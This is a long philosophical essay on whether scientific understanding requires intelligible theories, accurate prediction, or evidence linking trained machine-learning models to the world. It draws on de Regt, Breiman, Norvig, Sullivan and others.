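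Balmer's formula is a good test of this dispute. As k increases, k² / (k² − 4) gets closer to 1, so the lines of hydrogen must crowd together towards 364.56 nanometres and never pass it. Balmer could see consequences like this one without knowing anything about electrons. He seems to have understood something about the pattern, but not why hydrogen has it. Zhao and Wang's claim is harder to accept for the second kind of understanding.

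Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, use two imaginary programs to ask what is wrong with mere retrieval. LOOK-UP has a table of how far an object fell in certain times. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right and LOOK-UP gets 83%. But if the table lists only whole seconds and someone asks about 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Someone who thinks of understanding as an ability can therefore rank EQUATION higher despite its lower score, as long as that ability includes dealing with new cases.

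EQUATION still only does what the student does with the gas law. It works for any time, but it doesn't distinguish a feather from a cannonball. A chemist who has worked with an opaque gas network for a year might do better than either. If she has learned to anticipate how the pressure changes as the gas gets colder or denser, she can see consequences without running the network, and she may have a representation of the gas that she can alter in Wilkenfeld's sense. De Regt would still say that she lacks an explanation based on a theory.

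### Understanding without an explanation

Lipton's argument about Galileo's two stones was one of four he used to separate understanding from explanation. He identified understanding with the benefits of explanations, namely knowledge of causes, what must happen, what could happen, and how different things fit together. He then looked for people who get these benefits without explanations.

One of Lipton's examples is retrograde motion, the apparent backward movement of a planet across the night sky. A student who watches a mechanical model of the solar system may see how this happens as the Earth overtakes Mars, without being able to put it into words. In another example, someone has fixed a boxing match, but the boxer who was supposed to lose is knocked out before he can throw the fight. The fix does not explain his defeat, but a person who knows about it learns that he would have lost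 anyway. In the remaining case, scientists learn from worked examples to see that a new problem resembles an old one, often without being able to say how.

Kelp also uses the example of the two stones against de Regt and Dieks. A person who has followed Galileo's reasoning has no theory of gravity, only a constraint that any such theory has to satisfy, yet she seems to understand why acceleration does not depend on mass. Wilkenfeld's account fits this case better, because she has a representation of the two stones and finds the contradiction by switching between seeing them as one body and as two.

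Khalifa accepts that people can understand without an explanation but denies that this makes explanation less central to understanding. On his view, as Kelp describes it, the ideal is to know a correct and good explanation, and people without one understand to the extent that they have the benefits it would give them. This fits the planetary model, because the student would surely understand more if she could explain why Mars seems to go backwards. Kelp objects that even someone who knows a correct explanation may fall short of the ideal. A student might memorise that acceleration depends on the net force and not on mass alone, and gain very little from it.

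### Whether the ability is just knowledge of an explanation

Khalifa makes a more general objection to the use view in *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?* (2012). He argues that older ideas about explanation can replace de Regt and Dieks's account without loss, and sometimes with a gain. The gas example shows why this is appealing. Someone knows an explanation if she sees that heating raises the pressure because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Her ability to predict what the gas will do could simply result from knowing that explanation.

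Two of Kelp's cases support the idea that knowledge matters most for understanding. In the first, a woman invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants evolved from pygmy elephants that lived on the sea floor. She can alter the story and draw many conclusions from it. Even if the story happened to be true, she would not understand how elephants evolved, because she made it up. In the second, a being cannot draw inferences but never needs to, because it already knows everything, including what follows from what. Kelp thinks this being would understand everything.

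The elephant story is a serious problem for Wilkenfeld's account as it stands. De Regt can reply that the story rests on no theory and conflicts with the fossils, but this reply is weaker if the story is supposed to fit all the evidence. Khalifa similarly notes in his review that invented explanations seem able to meet all of de Regt's conditions. He also reports that de Regt accepts that a shadow explains the height of a flagpole in some contexts, which most critics of Hempel treated as absurd. The all-knowing being is less troubling, because nobody has ever had the answer to every question in advance, and the only practical sign that human beings know what follows from what is that they can work it out.

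The main reply to Khalifa is that a person can know an explanation without being able to use it, like Strevens's student who memorised where to draw the arrow. *EMU and inference* (Newman, 2014) similarly argues that the explanatory model of understanding neglects inference. According to *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025), Khalifa now concedes that even minimal understanding involves some abilities, though no special ones. To grasp an explanation, people need its concepts, and having a concept means being able to use it correctly.

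The two sides therefore disagree less than either suggests. If grasping the explanation of gas pressure includes being able to reason with the concept of a molecule, then someone who understands in Khalifa's sense and someone who understands in de Regt's sense will do equally well in most tests. The two views differ when the theory is false. Khalifa requires a correct explanation, so he would have to give Sommerfeld less credit than de Regt does. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, sides with de Regt, arguing that an inaccurate representation can give understanding if a person can use it to serve the interests that matter in the context.

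Lawler points out that de Regt offers his criterion as a sufficient condition for intelligibility, not a necessary one, so a scientist who fails it might still find the theory intelligible in another way. She also suspects that meeting the criterion is only a sign of intelligibility, much as fluent conversation is a sign that someone has learned French. A sign is enough for finding out who understands gases, but de Regt also wanted to say what understanding is.

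### Huygens's reaction to Newton

The philosopher Steffen Ducheyne tested de Regt and Dieks's account against the reception of Newton's theory of gravity. Christiaan Huygens, the leading physicist on the Continent, resisted the theory when Newton published it in 1687. Huygens believed that bodies can affect each other only by contact, and found the idea of attraction across empty space absurd. If intelligibility depends on a match between a scientist's skills and the qualities he values in a theory, Newton's theory should have been unintelligible to Huygens. Ducheyne argues that Huygens understood it perfectly well, both qualitatively and quantitatively, and that the condition is therefore too strong.

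Huygens's work on the shape of the Earth supports Ducheyne. Huygens calculated that the Earth's rotation should flatten it at the poles by about one part in 578, assuming that gravity pulls everything towards the centre with the same strength. Newton got about one part in 230 because he assumed that every part of the Earth attracts every other part. Huygens knew where the difference came from, and he could work out what followed from Newton's premises while believing that they were false.

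In the Brain Inspired interview, De Regt agreed that Huygens had the skill to use Newton's theory but could not accept that nature was like that. He therefore distinguishes scientific intelligibility, which is whether people can work with a theory, from metaphysical intelligibility, which is whether it fits their beliefs about what the world contains. Newton's theory was intelligible to Huygens only in the scientific sense. De Regt adds that metaphysical beliefs can be useful too, since the same mechanical picture of nature helped Huygens develop his wave theory of light.

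The distinction answers Ducheyne, but it weakens some of de Regt's evidence. He relies partly on what scientists wrote about each other's theories, and Huygens's case shows that a scientist may call a theory incomprehensible even though he can use it very well. Schrödinger's complaint about matrices might have been of the same kind. De Regt admits that it is hard to tell from historical records which skills a scientist had.

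### Whether a machine could qualify

If understanding is an ability, there is no obvious reason why only people should have it. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron and colleagues, including de Regt, argue that examiners should judge a machine as they judge a student, by what it can do. Physics exams test students without looking inside their heads, and Barman and colleagues see no reason why understanding should require a brain or consciousness.

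They propose a test with three levels of question. The lowest level is what-questions, which ask for facts, such as the charge of an electron. Hubert had complained in *Understanding Physics* (2021) that de Regt's theory left these out. The second level is why-questions, which ask for an explanation. Many of these are comparisons, such as why one patient recovered and another did not, and an examiner can vary the comparison so that a memorised answer won't do. The highest level is counterfactual questions. Some change a quantity within the model, such as how a weight on a spring would move if the spring were stiffer. Others introduce something from outside the model, such as the spring breaking. The score depends on the number of correct answers, with some questions weighted more than others.

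The gas network from the first section would do well on only some of this test's questions. It can give the pressure at a stated volume and say how much the pressure would change if the volume halved. But it cannot explain why the pressure is 40 bar and not 50, or predict what would happen if the molecules stopped attracting each other or the flask cracked. Barman and colleagues expect understanding to come in degrees, so they would not have to say either that the network understands gases or that it doesn't.

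Barman and colleagues also discuss an earlier test by the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues, in which an AI system teaches a theory to a human student and a human referee then questions both. If the referee can't tell which of them gives better explanations, the system counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher would fail with a bad student, and that a teacher and a student who were equally wrong would pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, using different questions, and test the teacher separately.

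Stuart denies that present-day AI has the practical kind of understanding. He distinguishes skills from mere abilities. People with sharp eyesight see more detail but don't understand more, whereas a doctor who has learned to find tumours in X-rays has understood something. The doctor's skill took practice, it is under her control, and she deserves credit for it. On Stuart's account, someone has practical understanding of a system if they have the skill to manipulate it reliably for their own ends and are responsible for gaining that skill. Responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not aware of what a protein is, so in his view it cannot be responsible for its successes. He thinks that explaining things and grasping a subject often require practical understanding too, and that in those cases AI can do neither.

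Stuart assumes that AI systems can't be responsible, without trying to prove it. He takes this to be the majority view among philosophers of AI and acknowledges that others dispute it. His requirement that understanding deserve credit is also open to doubt. Two students who can answer every question about gases equally well seem to understand gases equally, even if one studied for months and the other learned without effort. Stuart allows that people can understand very simple things, such as a stop sign, without deserving praise, but he treats these cases as marginal.

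Stuart's objections to the test are harder to dismiss. One condition of the test is that the machine has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon, and he doubts that questions and answers can reveal whether it does. He also grants that large language models, networks trained on huge amounts of text, may already be able to produce explanations and answer a broad range of counterfactual questions. He concludes that the test sets the wrong standard, though Barman and colleagues could reply that the models have some understanding.

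Chen and colleagues help show why evidence alone won't settle this. They distinguish accounts that define machine understanding by what a system can do from those that define it by what the system has inside, such as an internal representation of how things depend on one another. Either kind can include further conditions about the system's history or conscious experience. A high test score could amount to understanding only if understanding is an ability. On other accounts, it is indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues do not choose between the accounts, but they warn that even top-performing systems can become too closely fitted to popular tests and then struggle when the questions change slightly. This is a problem even for people who think understanding is an ability, because they mean a general ability. Barman and colleagues recommend keeping test answers off the internet for a similar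 reason.

They were still developing their own test in November 2025, when de Regt said on the podcast Brain Inspired that the group was concentrating on physics. A follow-up paper sorts the questions into types, and the group was inviting experts to submit more through a website. De Regt said the test should include open questions as well as calculations and multiple-choice questions, even though open questions are harder to mark.

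De Regt had his own reason to hesitate to call a machine's success real understanding. By using a test that measures only answers, he and his colleagues gave up the requirement that the one who understands has an intelligible theory, which was central to his account of human scientists. He leaves to further research whether a neural network can contain anything like a theory. He has also come to think that whether machines understand may matter less than whether scientists can make sense of what machines produce and use it to understand more themselves.

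## The view that accurate prediction is enough

De Regt hopes that scientists will be able to make sense of what machines produce. On the prediction view, they often do not need to, because a formula that reliably gives the right numbers already provides most of what science needs. Few people hold this view in its pure form. Its best-known defenders mainly want accuracy to come first, and they concede a good deal when critics press them.

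### Replacing the equation

*If Van der Waals was a neural network* argues for this view using the example of gases. It treats van der Waals's equation and a trained network as two summaries of the same measurements, and argues that there is no reason to prefer the one a human devised. It suggests that people, being good at handling physical things and poor at mathematics, might do better to collect data and let machines do the fitting. It also objects that scientists tend to keep their equations and lose the data behind them, which makes it impossible to compare an equation fairly with a network.

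The best evidence for this view comes from medicine. In a review that pooled many studies of diagnosis from medical images, trained networks detected 88.6% of the cases of disease, compared with 79.4% for health professionals. They also gave false alarms for 6.1% of healthy people, compared with 11.9%. The comparison is rough, since the networks and the professionals did not always see the same images. But a patient with a tumour needs a person or a network to find it, and gets little benefit from a doctor's explanation of a missed diagnosis.

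Gases are a less convincing example. The essay says that van der Waals found a and b by collecting data, which leaves out his reasoning about molecules. Because of that reasoning, a has a meaning beyond the pressure measurements, as it represents weak attractions between molecules. *Van der Waals forces*, a University of Delaware physics page, explains that the same attractions allow droplets to condense and help snowflakes to form. Someone could train a second network on droplets, and it might be very accurate, but they would have no hint from the two networks that gas pressure and condensation depend on the same force.

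### Whether expert physics is any easier to follow

Defenders of the prediction view also argue that most people can no more follow expert physics than they can follow the workings of a network. If someone asks a physicist why she believes in the Higgs boson, a particle connected with the way other particles get their mass, a short answer mostly conveys her confidence. A full answer would require perhaps ten years of study. Similarly, if a bank's network gives $14,200 as the most a customer should be lent, the explanation could be a reassuring summary or an account of billions of adjustable numbers that nobody has time to read. On this view, when people say that "we" understand physics, they mean that some specialists say they understand it and that the resulting technology works.

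This is true of outsiders, since a person who accepts the Higgs boson on authority understands it no better than a borrower understands the bank's network. But thousands of people have done the ten years of study and can find mistakes in each other's reasoning, whereas nobody has worked through the network. Some physics can also be explained briefly in a way that is true and useful. For example, a child who learns that heat makes gas molecules hit the walls of their container harder can work out why a football goes soft in the cold.

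Research on water complicates the impression that experts are also better at counterfactual questions, such as the one about molecules that stop attracting each other, which the gas network could not answer. Physics World reports how Tobias Morawietz and his colleagues used neural networks to explain why water is densest at 4 °C. As water cools, the bonds between a molecule and its four nearest neighbours get stronger and pull the group together, which makes the water denser. The group also becomes more rigid, so fewer other molecules can squeeze into it, which makes the water less dense. Weak van der Waals attractions moderate this rigidity, and the balance between the two effects puts the maximum density at 4 °C.

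The researchers isolated the role of these attractions by training networks on quantum-mechanical calculations with and without them. So a network can help answer a question about molecules that lack some of their attraction, provided that someone supplies examples. Those examples had to come from theory because no laboratory can produce such water. The physicist has an advantage because she can work out a case that nobody has recorded. This might turn out to be a difference of degree, if a network trained on enough different systems could do the same.

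### Short equations and long calculations

A short equation can be very hard to use. Schrödinger's equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, fits on one line. For hydrogen, a student can solve it with pen and paper and get Bohr's energy levels. But a molecule of carbon dioxide has 22 electrons, and each needs three numbers to give its position. Allowing just ten values for each number would mean storing 10⁶⁶ results, which no computer could do. Chemists rely on approximations and long computations instead, and defenders of the prediction view say that these look a lot like machine learning. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) drew a similar comparison with physicists, who accept that the equations for a system of molecules are extraordinarily difficult to interpret and extract what information they can.

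The comparison shows that a short equation can be hard to predict with, but the equation still has advantages over a fitted formula. It applies, with the same few constants, to carbon dioxide, ammonia and molecules that nobody has made, while a network trained on carbon dioxide is no use for ammonia. The equation also helps chemists choose their approximations. Because nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, chemists can treat the nuclei as standing still while they calculate how the electrons behave, and they can estimate the resulting error.

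### Breiman's two cultures of statistics

Breiman came to the subject through thirteen years of work as a consultant. On one project, he had to use a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments, to determine whether the compound contained chlorine. Standard statistical formulas worked poorly on the data. He and his colleagues built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and it was right about 95% of the time.

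When he returned to university research, he found that almost every paper began by assuming a formula for how nature had produced the data. He called this the data modelling culture and guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to it. They might assume that a person's salary is a weighted sum of 25 characteristics plus random noise, and then estimate the weights. The other 2%, the algorithmic modelling culture, treated nature's mechanism as unknown, looked for any function that predicted well, and tested it on data they had set aside.

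Breiman mainly objected that the majority's conclusions describe the formula they assumed, which may be a poor imitation of nature. Many formulas can also fit the same data about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the best one but imply that different variables matter. Networks have the same problem. When Breiman trained a small network 100 times from different random starting values, he got 32 different solutions with about the same error.

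Breiman's best example involved 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting that all of them would survive would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was wrong 17.4% of the time. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote on each patient, was wrong 12.3% of the time. Breiman then shuffled the values of one measurement at a time among the patients to see how much worse the forest became. Two closely related measurements stood out, and with either one alone the forest was wrong only 14.3% of the time. The regression had identified two different measurements as important. When he ran it with just those two, its error rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone would live.

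Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism, even if nobody can follow how they work. He saw prediction as the best test of whether to believe what a model suggests about nature, not as the only goal. The hepatitis study supports the idea that less accurate models are less reliable guides to the mechanism, because doctors who trusted the regression would have looked at the wrong measurements. It gives less reason to think that the forest had found the mechanism. A measurement can predict death because it is a symptom of a failing liver, and correcting the symptom might not save the patient.

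The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, recalls thinking that Breiman was trying to separate models that describe data from causal models, which describe the process that generates the data, although the word "cause" did not appear. Doctors want to know what affects patients' survival, whereas shuffling the forest's inputs shows what its predictions depend on. In a comment published with Breiman's paper, the statistician Brad Efron objected that although prediction alone is enough for a post office reading handwritten addresses, most statistical surveys ultimately aim to find causes. Breiman agreed that this is often the aim, and replied that people should put more faith in the variables that an accurate model identifies.

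### Chomsky and Norvig on models of language

The linguist Noam Chomsky criticized the view that accurate prediction is enough at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011. He said that statistical work on language relies on a notion of success new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He had also cited physics as an example in a 2010 lecture. Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* transcribes part of that lecture.

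The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, replied that scientists have always valued accurate description. He looked through one issue each of *Science* and *Cell* and judged that every article was more about modelling the world accurately than about insight. He admitted that he might be biased, and the exercise proves little. A better example of his is Newton's law of gravity, which contains a constant, G, that physicists have to estimate from experiments. The law is therefore also a model trained on data, so Chomsky can't object to fitting as such. However, when physicists estimate G, they already assume that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In a model with billions of adjustable numbers, almost everything has to be estimated from the data.

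Norvig also tested a claim of Chomsky's. In the 1950s Chomsky observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had seen neither before. He took this as evidence against models based on how often words occur together. Fernando Pereira later trained such a model on newspaper text, and it made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Norvig got a ratio of about 10,000 with a cruder model. He trained it only on books published between 1800 and 1954, so it could not have learned Chomsky's sentence from them.

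Another of Chomsky's arguments holds up better. In English, a verb agrees with its subject however many times "ever" is repeated between them, as in "she never, ever, ever fiddles" and "I never, ever, ever fiddle". A model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words cannot match the verb to its subject once there are enough "evers". Norvig accepts this but points out that it rules out only models of that kind. Chomsky found the fault by reasoning about the model's form. An accuracy score on ordinary text would hardly have revealed it, because people rarely write such sentences.

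The dispute is partly about what linguists are trying to understand. If the phenomenon is the pattern of words in English text, then a model that predicts the next word well has captured a lot of it. But if linguists want to understand the human ability to speak, the text is only evidence of that ability, and a model might predict it by a process quite unlike anything people do. Norvig argues that listeners have to work out what a speaker probably meant from noisy and ambiguous sounds, so their minds must use something like probabilities. This argument doesn't rely on a model's accuracy. It offers an explanation of how people understand speech, and accurate next-word prediction would not by itself show that the explanation is correct.

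Norvig also distinguishes accuracy from insight in his discussion of spelling. In a trillion words of English, the rule "i before e" is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after c" lowers this to 75%, because of words like "science" and "ancient". A large table of letter sequences could be far more accurate than either version, but Norvig says it would give no concise insight into how spelling works. That insight would require a model that included the sounds of words and the languages they came from.

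### Babylonian forecasts and Ionian theories

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin used ancient astronomy to argue that forecasting and understanding are separate achievements. The Babylonians forecast eclipses and the movements of the planets well without a theory of why they happened. The Ionians, Greek thinkers on the coast of what is now Turkey, had theories but could forecast very little. Anaximander, for instance, thought that the sun was fire showing through a hole in a huge hollow wheel, and that eclipses happened when the hole was blocked.

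The Babylonian methods used arithmetic. According to Jones, in *The Adaptation of Babylonian Methods in Greek Numerical Astronomy*, astronomers in the last five centuries BC combined sequences of numbers in elaborate ways to predict the apparent motions of the heavenly bodies. A simpler Babylonian rule, which still works, is that eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or 6,585 days and about eight hours. For example, a solar eclipse crossed Europe in August 1999, and the next one in the series crossed the United States in August 2017.

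Modern theory explains the number. An eclipse can happen only when a new or full moon is near one of the two points where the moon's path crosses the sun's. The moon returns to the same crossing point every 27.2122 days, and 242 of these returns take almost exactly as long as 223 lunar months. The extra eight hours let the Earth make a third of a turn, which is why the eclipse moved from Europe to America. The two periods differ by just under an hour, so the match slowly gets worse. Each series of eclipses therefore ends after roughly 1,300 years, which people who had only the rule would discover when a forecast failed.

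Toulmin's contrast shows that people can forecast well without understanding. It is weaker evidence that the Ionians understood, since Anaximander's theory was false and, on the derivation view, a false explanation is not enough for understanding. The Babylonians may also have had theories. Steele (2025), in *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science*, reports that historians still disagree about whether Babylonian astronomy was theoretical or merely fitted numbers to observations. Greek astronomers later adapted Babylonian methods, so a defender of the prediction view can say that the forecasts proved more useful than Anaximander's wheel.

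### Where to look for new data

*If Van der Waals was a neural network* concedes that equations have one advantage over neural networks. People can look at an equation, see where its results seem odd, and work out what to measure next. The essay attributes this advantage partly to scientists' reluctance to become data collectors for machines, which gives them little reason to build models that identify what data is needed. It calls the idea of scientists taking measurements chosen by such models "far-fetched".

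A model no longer has to be a readable equation to guide the collection of data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes laboratories in which a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program uses the result to help choose the next one. Ross King helped build two early systems, Adam and Eve. Adam, which studied yeast genes, stored rival hypotheses as statements in logic and picked experiments that would decide between them. Eve, which screened possible drugs, relied more on learning from its data which compounds to test next. Later laboratories have used methods like Eve's to search for catalysts, materials and proteins.

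These laboratories usually search a space that people have defined in advance, such as a set of compounds or a range of temperatures. Bohr's derivation implied that lines physicists had assigned to hydrogen came from helium, which led them outside the space they were searching. The goal of improving a formula for hydrogen would not have led a program to choose an experiment with a tube of helium. Breiman granted that simple models can suggest new areas of research and what further data to gather, at least when data are scarce.

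King writes that deep networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. His main example is AlphaFold, whose database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. But he denies that prediction alone makes a system a scientist. People usually choose the system's problem, training data and measure of success, and the system need not propose explanations or design a decisive experiment.

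### When conditions change

Accuracy on existing data is least helpful when conditions change. The statistician David Cox made this point to Breiman in another of the published comments. He accepted that a black box may be better for short-term forecasts, such as flood warnings. But people often want predictions about conditions quite different from those in the data. For example, they may want to know how many cancers the United States would avoid if it cut the medical use of X-rays by 10%. Cox thought that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted this passage and agreed with it.

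In the 1970s Breiman tried to predict the next day's ozone in Los Angeles from seven years of readings and more than 450 weather variables. Most of the ozone came from car exhaust, but traffic hardly varied from one weekday to the next, so daily changes in ozone depended on the weather. The project failed because it gave too many false alarms. Even perfect predictions could not have shown how much ozone would fall if cars became cleaner, because the data contained almost no variation in exhaust. A chemist who knew how sunlight turns exhaust into ozone could at least have estimated the drop.

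Norvig gives a smaller example, in which n judges of the US Supreme Court all shake hands with each other. There are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes, because each judge shakes n − 1 hands and this counts every handshake twice. Like the program LOOK-UP, a table that stops at nine judges gives no answer if Congress adds a tenth. The formula gives 45. Someone who knows why it holds can also adapt it to two hockey teams of n players each, who shake hands only with their opponents, and get n².

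A defender of the prediction view can accept all of these cases, because each is a failure to predict. The table gives no answer for ten judges, and the weather formula gives none for cleaner cars. Even Sommerfeld's neglect of spin led to wrong predictions once physicists applied a magnetic field. The defender can therefore say that understanding is simply accurate prediction over a wide enough range of conditions. That is hard to refute, but it requires much more than the test Breiman recommended, which measured accuracy on cases set aside from the same data. A model could get every one of those cases right and still fail as soon as conditions changed. Scientists choosing a model for new conditions need a reason to trust it before the results come in, and its score on the old data may not give them one.

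## The view that a trained model gives understanding when evidence ties it to the world

On the evidence view, the reason to trust a model has to come from outside it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan gives the best-known defence of this view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She accepts that nobody can follow how a large network reaches its answers, but argues that the main obstacle to using it to understand a phenomenon is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her argument begins with models that scientists already learn from without knowing in detail how they run.

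### Learning from a model without knowing how it runs

Suppose a climate model has to compute factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. One program might keep a running product as it counts. Another might treat 7! as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and multiply only when it gets down to 1. A climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the model uses, since both give 5,040. Sullivan calls part of a model an implementation black box when the scientist knows what it computes but not how.

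Her main example is a model of racial segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard with some empty squares. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three are of its own kind and five are of the other. The coins keep moving until all of them meet the threshold. By then the board is segregated, even though the rule allows any coin to stay where its kind is in the minority.

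Schelling wanted to know whether people's preferences about their neighbours could produce segregation on their own, without institutional racism. His model shows that they could. To learn this from the model, people have to know that its coins stand for residents and its empty squares for vacant homes. They don't need to know the path of any particular coin, or whether Schelling used a computer.

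Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, because it gives a possible cause of segregation without showing that it was the actual cause in any city. To show that, researchers needed evidence about why people move house. The first tests came about twenty years later and gave the idea limited support. The model then explained more, although nobody had learned anything important about the checkerboard in the meantime. If the tests had shown that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would not have explained segregation in any real city, however well people understood how the model worked.

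Sullivan says this argument has a limit, because someone who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out could learn nothing about preferences. But she thinks trained networks are less opaque than that, because their builders choose the layers, data and training method, and can check roughly which inputs matter most.

### Moles, medical records and faces

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque but supported by different amounts of evidence. The first classifies photographs of skin. Its developers trained it on labelled images of melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, and of healthy moles, and reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, and they use it to decide which moles to test, so a doctor can use the network to help explain to a patient why a particular mole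 needs a biopsy. Because the training images mostly showed white skin, the network is unreliable on other skin tones, which Sullivan treats as a limit on what it can help people understand. The evidence also supports only an explanation of why the doctor should test the mole, not of why its cells became cancerous.

The evidence that ties Deep Patient to the world is weaker. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained this network on the records of over 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 of them, using their earlier records to predict which of 78 conditions doctors would newly diagnose in 2014. It was 15% more accurate than the alternatives, and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of its builders, said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

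Deep Patient did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its builders suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test is weak evidence that a patient is ill. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than the development of disease. She thinks researchers can use it to suggest explanations of why people fall ill, but cannot establish those explanations until clinical trials or long-term studies test the patterns it has found.

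The third network used photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it picked out the gay person in 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Its developers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, took this as support for the theory that prenatal hormone exposure influences sexual orientation, which predicts that gay people will have features less typical of their sex. But they noted that the network relied partly on grooming and on the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan adds that other research counts against the theory or against a link between facial features and orientation. She concludes that the network gives no understanding of why people differ in sexual orientation.

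These cases give good reason to think that evidence matters, because a score of 91% added almost nothing to anyone's understanding of sexual orientation. They do not show that opacity is harmless, because the models were all opaque. Similarly, someone who grows three plants in the same dim room and waters them differently can learn that water matters, but can't conclude that light is unimportant.

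### Whether people also need to understand the network

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, two philosophers of science, made this objection and several others. They accept that understanding requires evidence, but argue that people's poor understanding of networks also limits what networks can help them understand.

They begin with the comparison with factorials. Anyone who knows what a factorial is has a rule that gives the right answer for every whole number, and can use it to check a program. Nobody has such a rule for what a network is supposed to compute. For example, a network might read handwritten digits on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible pictures, and the standard collection has labels for 70,000. For the rest, the network's users know only that it is usually right on pictures like the labelled ones.

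Schelling's model is a poor comparison for a similar reason. He chose its rule himself, and it is simple enough for people to work out, for example, what would happen if everyone wanted half their neighbours to be of their own kind. A network's rules come from training and involve too many numbers for anyone to reason with like this. What people know about a network, such as how its builders trained it, is much the same whether the network deals with moles or medical records. Sullivan replies that Schelling's rule is also general, since it could describe any kind of clustering. But the rule, unlike a training method, describes a possible cause of the phenomenon being modelled, in this case segregation.

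Räz and Beisbart also ask what kind of understanding Sullivan has in mind, and they find three benefits in her examples: accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations and ideas for further research. Even together, these do not explain why a patient fell ill. Deep Patient shows that one model can predict many diseases, which is a fact about prediction rather than disease. They think Sullivan's claim is plausible for a weaker kind of understanding, in which people see how the parts of a subject are connected, such as which entries in a medical record tend to come before which diseases. Understanding why something happens requires a nearly correct explanation, and they argue that people need to know more about the network to have one.

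Räz and Beisbart draw partly on an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels in collections of labelled images. Networks trained on the shuffled data still learned to give the assigned labels. Because those labels followed no pattern, the networks must have memorised the images, and they failed on new ones. Similar networks trained on the correct labels do well on new images. Standard theories of learning could not explain why networks that can memorise everything find general patterns instead, and later work has explained it only in part. Räz and Beisbart argue that people who do not know why a network succeeds on new cases cannot rule out that it relies on an accidental feature of the data.

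Sullivan could answer that relying on an accidental feature is a clear case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that the features a network uses, and the way it combines them, are facts about the network itself. On their view, the two problems are not independent, because learning how a network works is one way to find out whether it is suitably connected to the world. This is their best point, and Sullivan leaves room for it in a later paper, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*. Sullivan says there that the central question is how to reduce link uncertainty in each case, and what people need to know about the model to do so.

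Link uncertainty might also be low without anyone having an explanation. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart sets out a network's prediction as an argument. The forecast follows from one premise that gives the inputs, such as today's temperatures and air pressures, and another that tomorrow's weather depends on those inputs according to the network's formula. A long record of accurate forecasts is good evidence for the second premise, but that premise doesn't refer to a law, a cause or a mechanism. People who have only trained and run the network can't tell whether it can be broken down into statements that do.

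A conventional weather simulation also involves far more calculation than anyone can follow. But its builders put the laws of fluid motion into it, so they know its forecasts rest on laws that also explain how other fluids move. Beisbart therefore agrees with Sullivan that a calculation too long to follow need not prevent understanding. He thinks people lack a description, in terms of the weather, of what the network does.

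He also allows that people can learn about causes from a model without looking inside it. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a random forest on monthly global temperatures and on the factors that change how much energy the atmosphere gains or loses. The model reproduced the observed warming only with human influences included. This supports the conclusion that human activity caused at least part of the warming, if the model captured the relationships correctly and no omitted cause changed along with the human ones. Researchers must already know a good deal about the climate to judge whether these conditions hold, and the result does not explain how greenhouse gases warm the air.

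### Real patterns that answer the wrong question

In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir (2023) argue that "link uncertainty" covers two different problems. A model may lack evidence that connects it to the phenomenon, or the model and its data may misrepresent the phenomenon.

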